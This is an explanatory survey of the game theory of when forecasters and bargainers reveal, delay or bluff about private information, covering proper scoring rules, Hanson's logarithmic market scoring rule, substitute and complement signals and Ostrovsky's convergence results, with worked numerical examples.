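# Strategic Timing and Withholding of Information in Forecasting and Bargaining Among Agents

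## Private information and the reasons to hide or time it

Strategic timing of information is the choice of when to reveal what one knows, or whether to reveal it at all, based on how others might respond. Stock-market analysts make this choice when they publish earnings estimates that their rivals can read, as do traders placing orders and negotiators deciding how much to admit about what they want. Economists and computer scientists study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. They study it partly because a group forecasts worse than it could when its members withhold what they know, and because two parties who hide what they want can miss a deal that would have suited both.

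*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests large language models on a small version of the forecasting problem. Three models trade on whether a company's profit next quarter will exceed 1 million. Each learns whether sales in a different country will exceed 1 million. In the easiest version, the profit exceeds 1 million if at least two of the three sales figures do. The traders take turns moving a shared forecast, and each earns money by moving it towards the truth.

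Trader 1's *private signal* is the information that only it sees. Before any signals arrive, the traders share a *common prior*, the same starting beliefs: each sales figure has an even chance of clearing 1 million, independently of the others. Four of the eight equally likely combinations give a high profit, so the forecast should start at 0.5. Suppose all three figures are high. Trader 1 sees only its own, and infers that the profit will be high unless the figures for B and C are both low, which has a one-in-four chance. Its *posterior*, the belief it holds after taking the signal into account, is therefore 0.75.

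If trader 1 moves the forecast to 0.75, trader 2 can infer that the news from country A was good, because bad news would have moved the forecast to 0.25. Trader 2 also has good news from B and moves the forecast to 1, leaving trader 3 with nothing to add.

The *pooled information* is everything the three know between them, which in this example is enough to answer the question. *Information aggregation* is the process by which the forecast comes to reflect the pooled information, and here it took only two honest moves. But trader 2 assumed that trader 1 was honest. To check whether that assumption is justified, game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, which is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. When agents have private signals, their beliefs about one another must also be consistent with the plans they are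 actually following.

### Delay, silence, lying and haste

Keeping information back can mean several things, and the differences matter later when it comes to remedies.

In *strategic delay*, an agent reports honestly but late to take advantage of what others don't yet know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who gets one signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. The answer comes out on Wednesday. Every signal misses the true figure by the same unknown amount, upwards or downwards with equal chance, so anyone who has seen two different signals can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert speaks on Sunday, there is an even chance that the public works out the answer on Monday and the expert has nothing left to contribute. If the expert waits, there is a 75% chance that the three signals will not all agree,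 in which case the expert alone can announce the exact figure on Tuesday.

*Withholding* is the general term for not revealing a signal one could reveal. An agent can withhold a signal by staying silent. Someone selling a car with a failing gearbox, for example, may not mention it if no buyer asks. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, which leaves room between lies and full candour for statements that are true but not the whole truth. A trader who knows that sales are high in A, and says only that they are high in A or B, has not lied.

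Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information can be lying. On the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains, lying requires a statement, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie (unless the parties had agreed that silence would count as an answer). Some writers do count withholding with intent to deceive as lying. The narrower definition is more useful for studying incentives, because withholding and lying need different models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic theory of direct communication into two traditions. In the first, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, others can verify what an agent says, so the agent can withhold information but cannot lie. The second goes back to Crawford and Sobel, and its best-known case is cheap talk, where there is no penalty for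 sending a false message. A forecasting market fits neither description very well, because traders can lie but have to bet money to do it.

In the sales example, trader 1 lies if it has good news but moves the forecast down to 0.25, where a trader with bad news would put it. Chen, Reeves and colleagues call this bluffing in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*. They use "strategic reticence" for delaying, abstaining, and moving the forecast only part of the way towards one's belief. The partial move is hard to classify because a trader who believes 0.75 and stops at 0.6 has withheld information but, if a forecast counts as a statement of belief, has also said something untrue.

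Agents also rush because of what they expect others to do. An agent that fears a rival will get there first acts on weak evidence when it could have collected more. Hill and Stein (2025) found this in *Race to the Bottom*, a study of scientists who work out the structures of proteins. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and the scientists completed them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

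Ban requires a payment rule to make experts truthful, bring out all their signals, do so promptly, and limit the payer's possible loss. The expert who reports late fails only on promptness, while the seller who stays silent never discloses the signal. A hasty agent can be truthful, open and prompt, since it immediately reports the little it knows, but the group misses evidence that agents would have gathered had they stayed longer.

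### Paying for one honest forecast

Start with the simplest arrangement, where one forecaster reports once and the payer later learns what happened. A scoring rule sets the payment from the reported probability and the outcome. It is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a higher expected payment than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Forecasting platforms still use such rules: Good Judgment Open scores its users with Brier's quadratic rule and Metaculus with the logarithmic one. (Many statisticians write the score as a penalty, so that lower is better. Market designers mostly write it as a reward.)

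The logarithmic rule pays ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, where *r* is the reported probability. Both numbers are negative, but the payer can add a constant without changing anybody's incentives. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and is tempted to sound surer:

- Report 0.7: expected score 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.611
- Report 0.9: expected score 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.765

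The bolder report scores about 0.25 higher than the honest one if the event happens and about 1.10 lower if it does not, so its expected score is lower for a forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance. For any belief *q*, the expected score is highest when the report *r* equals *q*. The expected score is *q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*), and its slope, *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), is positive below *r* = *q*, zero at *r* = *q* and negative above it.

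Some rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose a forecaster is paid the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If they believe an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, reporting 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, reporting 0.9 earns 0.66, and reporting 1 earns 0.70. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses this linear score as its example of an improper rule, because the score rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

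Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting honestly, but those who dislike risk or have a stake in the event may still misreport their beliefs. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) mentions these complications and a partial remedy, which is to pay in lottery tickets to deal with risk aversion. He adds that people who use scoring rules in practice don't usually consider these complications big problems.

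### Hanson's market scoring rule

A scoring rule gets a number out of one person. Ask ten people and one may get ten numbers, with no agreed way of combining them. An ordinary betting market does produce a single number, but it needs people willing to bet against each other, and a rational trader should be wary of anyone eager to take the other side. If one person knows something and everybody else knows that they know nothing, there may be no trade at all. Hanson's *market scoring rule* lets people share one scoring rule by taking turns:

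1. A patron who wants a forecast chooses a proper scoring rule *S* and posts a starting forecast *r*₀, preferably her own belief.
2. Anyone may replace the current forecast *r* with a new one, *r*′, after setting aside enough money to cover the worst loss this could bring.
3. When the outcome arrives, the person who made the change receives *S*(*r*′) and pays *S*(*r*), the score of the forecast they replaced. The net payment is *S*(*r*′) − *S*(*r*).

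Each user pays off the one before, so the patron only has to pay the last. Written out for *T* changes, the payments are

[*S*(*r*₁) − *S*(*r*₀)] + [*S*(*r*₂) − *S*(*r*₁)] + … + [*S*(*r*_T) − *S*(*r*_T−1)] = *S*(*r*_T) − *S*(*r*₀).

Everything in the middle cancels. It makes no difference to the patron whether three people trade or three thousand.

With the logarithmic rule, this is called the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, or LMSR, which Galanis used. The scores are multiplied by a number *b*, which sets the size of the stakes and works out at £100 in those markets. Once the profit turns out high, trader 1 earns 100 × ln(0.75/0.5), or £40.55, for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75, and trader 2 earns £28.77 for moving it from 0.75 to almost 1. The total is £69.31, or 100 × ln 2, which is the most the patron can lose when the forecast starts at 0.5. With *n* possible outcomes and an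 even starting forecast, the limit is *b* ln *n*. More generally, Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) shows that a patron who starts from her own beliefs can expect to pay at most *b* times the entropy of that starting forecast, which measures how uncertain it is.

Most users of such a market see shares and prices. A share pays a fixed sum if the event happens. An automated dealer raises the share's price as people buy, and the price serves as the forecast. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

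For someone who moves once, honesty carries over from the simple scoring rule. The old forecast *r* is already fixed, so the only thing left to maximise is the expected value of *S*(*r*′), and the best *r*′ is the true belief. Trader 1, who believes 0.75 and finds the forecast at 0.5, expects to make about £13 by being honest. (That is an average over both outcomes. The £40.55 is what it gets if the profit is high.)

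### What changes with a second move

Hanson concedes in a note to his 2003 paper that this argument ignores how a report can influence later reports and, through them, the profit from reporting again. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) therefore call the rule *myopically* incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is best for a *myopic agent*, which maximises the payoff of its current move and ignores later ones. A *strategic agent* also considers later moves. Galanis applied this distinction by instructing some models to maximise their expected payoff in the current round only and others to maximise the sum over all rounds.

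To see how much a second move can be worth, suppose trader 1 moves again after trader 3, so that the order is 1, 2, 3, 1. Traders 2 and 3 move only once each, so honesty is best for them, given what they believe about trader 1. Trader 1 again has good news from country A, and the forecast starts at 0.5.

If trader 1 is honest straight away, it expects to earn £13. The other two traders then supply the remaining information, so the last move earns nothing.

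Suppose trader 1 instead leaves the forecast at 0.5, and the others infer nothing from that. Half the time, B and C agree, which determines the answer without trader 1, so trader 1 earns nothing. The other half of the time, they disagree and cancel out, so the forecast is at 0.5 when trader 1's turn comes again. Trader 1 alone then knows the answer, which is worth £69. On average, waiting earns about £35.

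Lying earns trader 1 even more, if the others believe it. Trader 1 moves the forecast down to 0.25, which costs it about £42 in expectation. Whenever B and C disagree, traders 2 and 3 think that two of the three sales figures are low and push the forecast towards 0, although the right answer is 1. Even if they stop at 0.01, trader 1 can move the forecast back up to 0.99 and collect about £460. B and C disagree half the time, so the lie makes roughly £190 on average. The patron's bill stays just as small, and most of the money comes from the two honest traders.

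Traders who expect everyone to be honest would believe the lie, because an honest trader with bad news would also report 0.25. So honest play by everyone is not an equilibrium of this four-move market. But the lie might not keep earning £190, because traders who expected lies would give less weight to a report of 0.25. Working out what happens then takes much more mathematics. Gao, Zhang and Chen make the general point in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that a trader with several moves may misreport to mislead others and profit from their mistakes. Whether this is profitable depends on whether one signal is worth less or more once the others are known.

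### Forecasting and bargaining

The discussion so far has concerned a fact that will eventually become known. The traders disagree about the company's profit only because they have seen different information. Two forecasters with the same prior would reach the same posterior if they shared all their signals.

Bargainers who pooled their information would still want different prices. Suppose a firm would sell a machine for anything above £60,000 and a buyer would pay up to £100,000. These limits are their reservation prices. The pooled information shows that the sale should go ahead, but not how to divide the £40,000 gain, and a seller who admits to £60,000 invites an offer of £61,000. So each side has a reason to misstate its reservation price in its own favour, and if both go too far, the sale falls through.

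Scoring rules do little to make a seller reveal the lowest price it would accept. They work because the payer can compare a report with the eventual outcome, but no later event reveals that price. There is also usually no third party who pays for honesty, so whatever one side gives up by being frank goes to the other. Real negotiations often combine this problem with hidden facts that can be checked. The seller of the car with the bad gearbox knows both its lowest price and the gearbox's condition, but a mechanic can check only the gearbox.

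## When forecasters hurry and when they wait

The smallest market in which timing matters has two traders and three turns. Alice changes the shared forecast, Bob changes it, and Alice changes it again before the market closes. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, point out that solving this Alice-Bob-Alice game was often the key step towards results about markets of any size.

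Alice and Bob each hold one private signal. They share a prior over both the signals and the outcome, so each knows which signals the other might have. They know the order of moves in advance and care only about their expected winnings. The market uses Hanson's scoring rule and starts at the prior.

Two of the three moves are easy to predict. Bob moves only once, so he does best by reporting what he believes after seeing his own signal and Alice's move. Alice's last move is also honest, because she has no later move to profit from. Her opening move is harder to predict, since she can report her true belief, leave the forecast unchanged, move it part of the way toward her belief, or push it in the wrong direction.

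Suppose Alice can work out Bob's signal from his report. Her last move then sets the forecast to what their combined information supports, whatever she reported first. The payments in between cancel, so together they earn the final forecast's score minus the starting forecast's score. Alice's opening report affects only how they split this total. Ban shows that her best opening report is therefore the one that leaves Bob with the least.

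### What a signal earns

Alice's options are easier to compare if we measure her pay in bits, the unit of information used in information theory. The entropy of a forecast in bits is −∑ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 0.25 has 0.811 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits.

Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from *r* to *r*′ earns log₂(*r*′/*r*), which is log₂ *r*′ − log₂ *r*. If the forecast is honest, the average of log₂ *r*′ is minus the entropy of the new forecast, and the average of log₂ *r* is minus the entropy of the old one. So the trader's expected pay is the expected fall in entropy. Write *W* for the outcome, *X* for the trader's signal and *h* for everything that earlier moves have made public:

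expected pay = H(*W* | *h*) − H(*W* | *h*, *X*) = I(*X*; *W* | *h*)

The last expression is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, given what is already public. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves this equality and uses it to rederive several older results about timing.

At the £100 stakes in Galanis's markets, one bit is worth £69.31. In the sales example, trader 1 expected to earn £13 (0.189 bits) by being honest right away and £35 (0.5 bits) by waiting.

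A forecaster can earn different amounts from the same signal at different times, because *h* changes. If Alice reveals her signal *A* at the start, she earns I(*A*; *W*). If she waits until Bob has revealed *B*, she earns I(*A*; *W* | *B*).

### Two witnesses to one coin

Somebody has tossed a fair coin and covered it. Alice and Bob each have their own witness, who reports the result correctly 80% of the time. The witnesses make their mistakes independently, so their reports are *conditionally independent* signals, meaning that if you already know how the coin landed, learning Alice's signal doesn't help you predict Bob's.

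If Alice reveals her signal first, the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722, so she earns 0.278 bits.

If Alice waits, Bob earns those 0.278 bits and leaves the forecast with an entropy of 0.722. The witnesses agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and Alice then moves the forecast to about 0.94 for the side they both named, where the entropy is 0.323. The other 32% of the time they disagree, and she moves the forecast back to 0.5, where the entropy is 1. The average entropy after her forecast is 0.539, so she earns only 0.182 bits, about a third less than if she had gone first.

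She might still hope to do better by revealing a little now and the rest later. Chen and colleagues, in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, rule this out by looking at what is left for Bob. With conditionally independent signals, his expected profit is

H(*B* | Alice's move) − H(*B* | *W*)

Alice cannot affect the second term. The first term is the uncertainty about Bob's signal that remains after her move, so it is smallest when her move reveals as much as possible about what Bob has seen. No hint based on her signal can reveal more than the signal itself. In the coin example, Bob gets 0.904 − 0.722 = 0.182 bits if Alice is fully honest, 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits if she is silent, and an amount between the two if she partly reveals her signal.

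### Two coins and one question

Now Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. The market predicts whether both coins are heads. The forecast starts at 0.25, with an entropy of 0.811 bits.

If Alice reveals her coin first, the forecast goes to 0.5 when she has heads and to 0 when she has tails. The average entropy afterwards is 0.5 bits, so she earns 0.311 bits. Bob's coin then removes any remaining uncertainty, and he earns 0.5 bits.

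If Alice waits, Bob moves first and earns 0.311 bits for his coin. Half the time he has tails, so the forecast drops to 0 and Alice earns nothing. Otherwise he has heads and moves the forecast to 0.5. Only Alice then knows the answer, which earns her a full bit, so she averages 0.5 bits.

| Expected pay in bits | Alice reveals first | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses, one coin: Alice | 0.278 | 0.182 |
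| Two witnesses, one coin: Bob | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Two coins, both heads?: Alice | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Two coins, both heads?: Bob | 0.5 | 0.311 |

Here a partial hint does not help Alice either. The coins are independent, so an early hint about hers does not help anyone guess Bob's, and it can only make his coin more useful for answering the question. As long as Bob interprets her move correctly, he earns at least the 0.311 bits he would have earned after silence. Alice can therefore earn at most 0.5 bits, which she already gets by staying silent.

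For silence to be an equilibrium, Bob must also respond to unexpected moves in a sensible way that gives Alice no reason to make them. In the two-coin example, Bob can follow a recipe from Gao and colleagues and answer an opening report of *r* with 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*) if he has heads, and with 0 if he has tails. Alice's expected total is then a constant plus ½ log₂[(1 − *r*)(1 + 2*r*)], whichever way her coin landed. This is largest at *r* = 1/4, where the forecast already stands, so she leaves it there.

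The same reasoning applies to the sales example, because sales in the three countries are independent, like the coins. Lying earned trader 1 about £190 on average while the other traders believed the lie. Once they interpret trader 1's moves correctly, trader 1 can't average more than £35, which it gets by keeping quiet.

### Substitutes and complements

In economics, two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other worth less, and complements if it makes the other worth more. Signals can also be substitutes or complements. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each adds less once she has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither alone helps much in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are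 close together.

For the logarithmic rule, there is a compact way to see which force is stronger:

I(*A*; *W*) − I(*A*; *W* | *B*) = I(*A*; *B*) − I(*A*; *B* | *W*)

The left side is what Alice gains by going first. The right side is the information the two signals share, minus the information they share once the outcome is known. If the signals are conditionally independent given the outcome, the second term on the right is zero and Alice can't lose by going first. If they are unconditionally independent, the first term on the right is zero and she can't lose by waiting. The difference is 0.096 bits for the two witnesses and −0.189 bits for the two coins.

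Conditionally independent signals are typically effects of a fact that is already settled. Chen and colleagues give the example of a batch of products, of which 1% break in the first month if the materials are good and 10% if they are bad. Each buyer knows only whether their own has broken. Independent signals tend to help determine the outcome, as in an election, where each voter knows only their own vote and the votes together decide who wins.

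Chen and colleagues proved the result about hurrying for a logarithmic market on a yes-or-no question, with any finite number of moves and risk-neutral traders. If the signals are conditionally independent, there is an equilibrium in which every trader reports honestly at the first opportunity. It is the only equilibrium if every signal changes its owner's belief and different signals lead to different beliefs. The two witnesses meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues also showed that prompt honesty is not an equilibrium when the signals are independent, but they did not determine what traders would do instead.

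Gao and colleagues answered that in 2013. In the three-move game with independent signals, Alice's only equilibrium strategy is to reveal nothing until Bob has finished. With more traders, the order of their last moves determines when they reveal information. In every equilibrium, each trader reveals nothing until the trader who finishes just before them has made their final move, and reveals everything by their own final move. If Ann, Ben and Cat move in that order, twice each, Ben reveals nothing until Ann's second move is over, and Cat reveals nothing until Ben's is. Ann may reveal information on her first move but doesn't have to, so there is an equilibrium in which the forecast doesn't change during the first half of the market.

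This theorem needs a condition called *distinguishability*. Roughly, every signal must make some difference to the forecast whatever the others have seen, and traders must be able to work out one another's signals from honest reports. The two coins fail it, because if Alice has tails, Bob's coin makes no difference to the answer. (That is why the example needed an argument of its own.)

Many pairs of signals are neither conditionally independent nor independent, so Chen and Waggoner looked for a definition that would cover them. Let V(*A*) be the expected score of someone who sees *A* and then reports honestly. Two signals are substitutes if, for every *A*′ that contains some but not all of the information in *A*,

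V(*A*′ and *B*) − V(*A*′) ≥ V(*A* and *B*) − V(*A*)

and if the same holds with the signals' roles exchanged. In words, *B* adds less the more one already knows. For complements, the inequality points the other way.

The strength of the definition depends on what counts as *A*′. In the weak version, someone either has a signal or doesn't. The moderate version also allows summaries, such as learning only whether a die roll was odd or even. The strong version allows summaries with random noise. Analyzing traders requires the strong version, since a trader who can move a forecast anywhere can also reveal a noisy version of what they know.

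With distinguishable signals, Chen and Waggoner then proved results in both directions:

- If the signals are strong substitutes, with the inequality strict, traders rush in every equilibrium, whoever holds which signals and whatever the order of moves. Each has told the truth before the next trader's first chance to move.
- If they are not strong substitutes, there is some order of moves for which no equilibrium has everyone rushing.
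- If they are strong complements, again strictly, traders delay as long as possible in every equilibrium, as in Gao and colleagues' theorem.
- If they are not strong complements, there is some group of traders and some order of moves for which no equilibrium has everyone delaying.

(In all but the first of these, "equilibrium" excludes plans that rest on threats a trader would not carry out.)

The definition of substitutes includes the scoring rule, because V depends on it, so the same two signals might be substitutes under one rule and not under another. Chen and Waggoner's general results are negative on whether a market designer can choose a rule that makes any given signals substitutes.

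The definitions also apply outside prediction markets. Chen and Waggoner use them to explain an earlier model of question-and-answer forums by Jain and colleagues, in which each user may post only one answer but can choose when. In one version, the asker has a secret standard and rewards the first answer that brings the accumulated information up to that standard. The standard is equally likely to take any possible value, so a user's chance of winning is proportional to what their answer adds to the existing ones. Users post as soon as they can if their information is substitutes, but hold back if it is complements.

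### Bluffing

Unlike a forecaster who stays silent, one who bluffs pays up front for moving the forecast the wrong way, and recovers the money only if someone believes the bluff.

With the two coins, Bob can't simply trust Alice, because she would gain too much by bluffing. Suppose he does trust her, and she has tails but moves the forecast from 0.25 to 0.5, as she would with heads. She knows the answer is no, so she loses 0.585 bits on this move. Half the time Bob has heads, concludes that both coins are heads and moves the forecast to 1. Alice then moves it to 0, and under the logarithmic rule her reward has no upper limit.

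In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues analyze a restricted game in which Bob knows that Alice might bluff, and she must open either honestly or as if she had heads. Under their formula, with fair coins, she plays honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise opens as if she had heads, whatever her coin shows. After she reports 0.5, Bob thinks there is a 75% chance that she has heads, so if he also has heads, he moves the forecast to 0.75 instead of 1. This limits how much he can lose, and Alice earns the same on average whether she bluffs or not.

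She earns 0.415 bits on average, more than the 0.311 she would earn by always telling the truth. Staying silent would have earned her 0.5, but the restricted game doesn't allow it. If silence is allowed, bluffing is no longer part of an equilibrium. So for independent signals, the theory predicts that traders will delay rather than lie, at least if they understand one another's incentives.

Waiting does not always help, even when the forecast depends on two coins. In another example from Chen and colleagues, traders again forecast whether both coins are heads. Alice sees one coin. Bob has an even chance of seeing that same coin, and otherwise sees nothing. Alice reports honestly at once, because if she waited, Bob would reveal her only information half the time, cutting her expected score from 0.311 bits to 0.156.

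The payment rule can also lead traders to withhold information even when they trade only once. In a *dynamic parimutuel market*, traders buy shares in outcomes, and those who backed the right one divide the pool of money. A winning share pays less if others buy many more of the same shares later. Chen and colleagues consider a trader who thinks an event has a probability *p* above 0.5 and knows that the next trader has perfect information. She does best by moving the market's probability from 0.5 to *p*², or by not trading if *p*² is below 0.5. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 moves the market only to 0.64, and one who believes it is 0.7 stays out. Under Hanson's rule, both would report their full belief.

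### Signals that are a bit of both

The clean results apply to evidence that is all of one kind, which is rare in practice. Two analysts who follow the same company have probably read the same accounts, so much of what they know overlaps. But one may also have talked to a supplier and the other to a customer, and what they learned may mean little until someone combines it.

Chen and Waggoner build an example of this sort, in which the event has two parts. Alice and Bob both know the answer to part one. Part two depends on whether two further fair coins match. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, and neither coin alone gives any information about part two.

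Suppose that traders can show their evidence as well as move the forecast, an assumption Kong and Schoenebeck make in their analysis of this game. The logarithmic rule pays 1 bit for each part:

- If Alice reveals everything at the start, she earns 1 bit for part one, and Bob earns 1 bit by completing part two.
- If she reveals nothing until the end, Bob earns the bit for part one, and she earns the bit for part two.
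- If she reveals part one immediately and keeps her coin until the end, she earns both bits. Bob earns nothing, because his coin alone doesn't improve the forecast.

So Alice reveals one half of her information immediately and holds back the other half. An observer who saw only her first move might conclude that she had nothing more to say. Kong and Schoenebeck mention that even with a single bit of information, an agent can want to release part of it immediately and part of it last.

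Classifying these signals as weak substitutes or weak complements is little use here, because Alice's best plan is the same in both cases. They count as weak substitutes if part one pays slightly more than part two, and as weak complements if part two pays slightly more.

Little is known about mixtures in general. Gao and colleagues studied the three-move game for signals that are neither independent nor conditionally independent, in the case where Alice's signal has only two possible values. If an equilibrium exists, there is one in which Alice tells the truth, stays silent, or makes an ambiguous report that always follows one of her signals and sometimes follows the other. They gave a numerical example in which telling the truth immediately is an equilibrium, so that outcome doesn't require either kind of independence. They did not prove that every such game has an equilibrium.

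Anunrojwong and colleagues used *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of how someone can steer another person's beliefs by committing in advance to a policy about what to disclose. They asked what policy Alice would choose if she had to announce it to Bob and stick to it. Their main result is that this policy is also part of an equilibrium, to within a negligible error, in the ordinary market where she makes no promises. If Bob expects some other policy while Alice follows her best one, he misinterprets her report and earns less than if he had known her policy. Because their combined earnings are fixed, Alice gains what he loses. This turns a question about two people's beliefs about each other into a one-person problem, which a computer can solve efficiently in some cases, such as when Alice's signal has only a few possible values and the scoring function is smooth. They left the general case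 open.

### Who moves when

All these results assume the traders know the order of moves, but most real markets let people trade when they like. The assumption matters most for delay. Alice waits because she knows she will get another turn and Bob won't. If she thought the market might close early, or that Bob might also be waiting, waiting would be riskier.

Some of the theory still holds when the order of trading isn't fixed. Chen and colleagues let Alice see her signal and then choose whether to move before or after Bob, with one move each. There is an equilibrium in which she always goes first if their signals are conditionally independent, and one in which she always goes second if the signals are independent. Gao and colleagues argue informally that if *m* traders with independent signals each pick one of *n* stages to trade in, where *m* is less than *n*, they all delay and reveal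 nothing in the first *n* − *m* stages. What happens after that depends on how the market handles simultaneous trades.

The usual method of reasoning backwards from the end does not work when a market has no last move. Chen and colleagues show that if signals are independent, no equilibrium of such a market reveals all the information in a finite number of trades, but Michael Ostrovsky has found conditions under which the forecast still converges on the right answer.

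The theory also requires traders to know a lot. Alice must know how her signal relates to Bob's to decide whether to hurry, and Bob must know what her silence would mean. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested whether people behave this way. They ran laboratory markets with Hanson's scoring rule, varying whether participants had conditionally independent or independent information and whether they traded in an order that everyone knew beforehand or in no set order. According to Gao and colleagues, when the order was fixed and known, participants' strategic behaviour was in line with Chen and colleagues' predictions.

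Jian and Sami also found that markets with a fixed sequence of trades were more accurate. A known last turn makes it safe for traders to wait, but in the theory, waiting only slows the forecast down. Every trader still tells the truth on their final move, so the market should end with an accurate forecast. A fixed order may also make reports easier to interpret, because everyone can tell whose turn it was and whether that person chose to leave the forecast alone. In an open market, others can't tell whether an inactive trader is withholding information or is just away.

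## Whether all the information comes out in the end

When traders hold back until their last turn, the forecast is late but not necessarily wrong. Aggregation is *prompt* if the forecast reflects the traders' pooled information once every trader has had a turn, and *eventual* if it does so at any point before trading ends. Some markets don't achieve even eventual aggregation, although every trader is honest and nobody waits.

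### A price that sticks

Alice and Bob again each see one fair coin, but now the market, which opens at 0.5, is on whether the coins match. Whichever side Alice sees, Bob's coin has a 0.5 probability of matching it. Her honest report is therefore 0.5, and Bob learns nothing from it, so his honest report is 0.5 for the same reason. The price stays at 0.5, even though the two coins together determine the answer.

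Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, takes an equivalent example from a 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis and uses it to explain when this can happen. The traders deal in a *security*, an asset whose value depends on the state of the world. (For a yes-or-no question, it pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise, so its price is the forecast.) The security is *non-separable* if there is some prior and some price *v* for which both of these hold:

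- The security might turn out to be worth something other than *v*.
- Every trader expects it to be worth exactly *v*, whichever of the possible signals they have received.

If no such prior and price exist, the security is *separable*. The definition covers every possible prior because shared beliefs change during trading, and a price that moves at first could later get stuck.

Ostrovsky credits DeMarzo and Skiadas with a test that makes the definition easier to use. For a yes-or-no question, the test assigns a number to each signal that each trader might hold. The security is separable if these numbers can be chosen so that the sum for the signals traders actually hold is positive whenever the answer is yes and negative whenever it is no. The security based on the company whose profit is high when at least two of three countries have high sales meets this condition, with +1 for good news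 and −1 for bad news.

The matching coins fail. Write *a* for Alice's votes and *b* for Bob's. The votes would have to satisfy

*a*(heads) + *b*(heads) > 0 and *a*(tails) + *b*(tails) > 0

when the coins match, and

*a*(heads) + *b*(tails) < 0 and *a*(tails) + *b*(heads) < 0

when they differ. Adding up the inequalities for matching coins makes the sum of all four votes positive, and adding up those for differing coins makes the same sum negative.

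Many natural securities are separable. Ostrovsky shows that a security is separable if its value is the sum of the traders' signals, rises steadily with that sum, or is the lowest, highest or middle signal. A security that pays in exactly one state of the world, such as one that pays only if both coins are heads, is also separable.

### What Ostrovsky proved

The theorem assumes a fixed number of risk-neutral traders who share a prior over a finite number of states and whose pooled information determines the security's value. They take turns making forecasts under a market scoring rule based on any strictly proper scoring rule, and everyone sees every forecast. The market has infinitely many turns in a limited time, with ever shorter gaps between them.

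If the security is separable, the forecast converges to the true value in every equilibrium, meaning that the probability that it is off by more than any given amount falls towards zero as trading goes on. If the security is non-separable, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the forecast doesn't converge. It makes no difference whether the signals are substitutes or complements. Ostrovsky also proves the result for a more conventional market, in which some people trade for reasons unrelated to information.

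The proof uses an imaginary outsider who starts with the common prior, knows the traders' strategies and watches every forecast. The outsider's beliefs must settle down over time, because they are bounded and on average each new belief equals the one before it. If they settle while more than one value of the security is still possible, then, because the security is separable, some trader can expect to profit by changing the forecast, and this profit doesn't shrink to zero as the market goes on. A trader who never takes such a profit isn't playing their best strategy, so the traders' strategies can't be an equilibrium.

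The theorem does not establish how quickly the information comes out, and when signals are independent, a finite number of trades is not guaranteed to be enough. It also does not show that an equilibrium exists, a question Ostrovsky left open for the scoring-rule market without discounting.

However, a slight bias in one coin can stop the price from sticking. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 60% of the time. Alice then honestly reports 0.6 if she has heads and 0.4 if she has tails, and Bob can work out the answer. Ostrovsky notes that almost any prior prevents sticking in this way if the traders don't randomise, but leaves open the case where they do. If Bob's coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, Alice's honest report is 0.501 or 0.499. At the £100 stakes used earlier, she can expect to earn only about a fiftieth of a penny by reporting honestly, and Bob has to tell the two reports apart.

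### Vague beliefs and costly research

The theorem also assumes that traders can assign a definite probability to every event. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) drop that assumption in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*. Their traders have a range of priors and are *ambiguity averse*, meaning that they choose the report with the highest worst-case expected payoff across those priors.

Suppose such a trader finds the forecast at a value that one of their priors supports. Leaving it there earns zero for certain. Because the scoring rule is proper, any change has a negative expected payoff under that prior, so the trader doesn't change the forecast.

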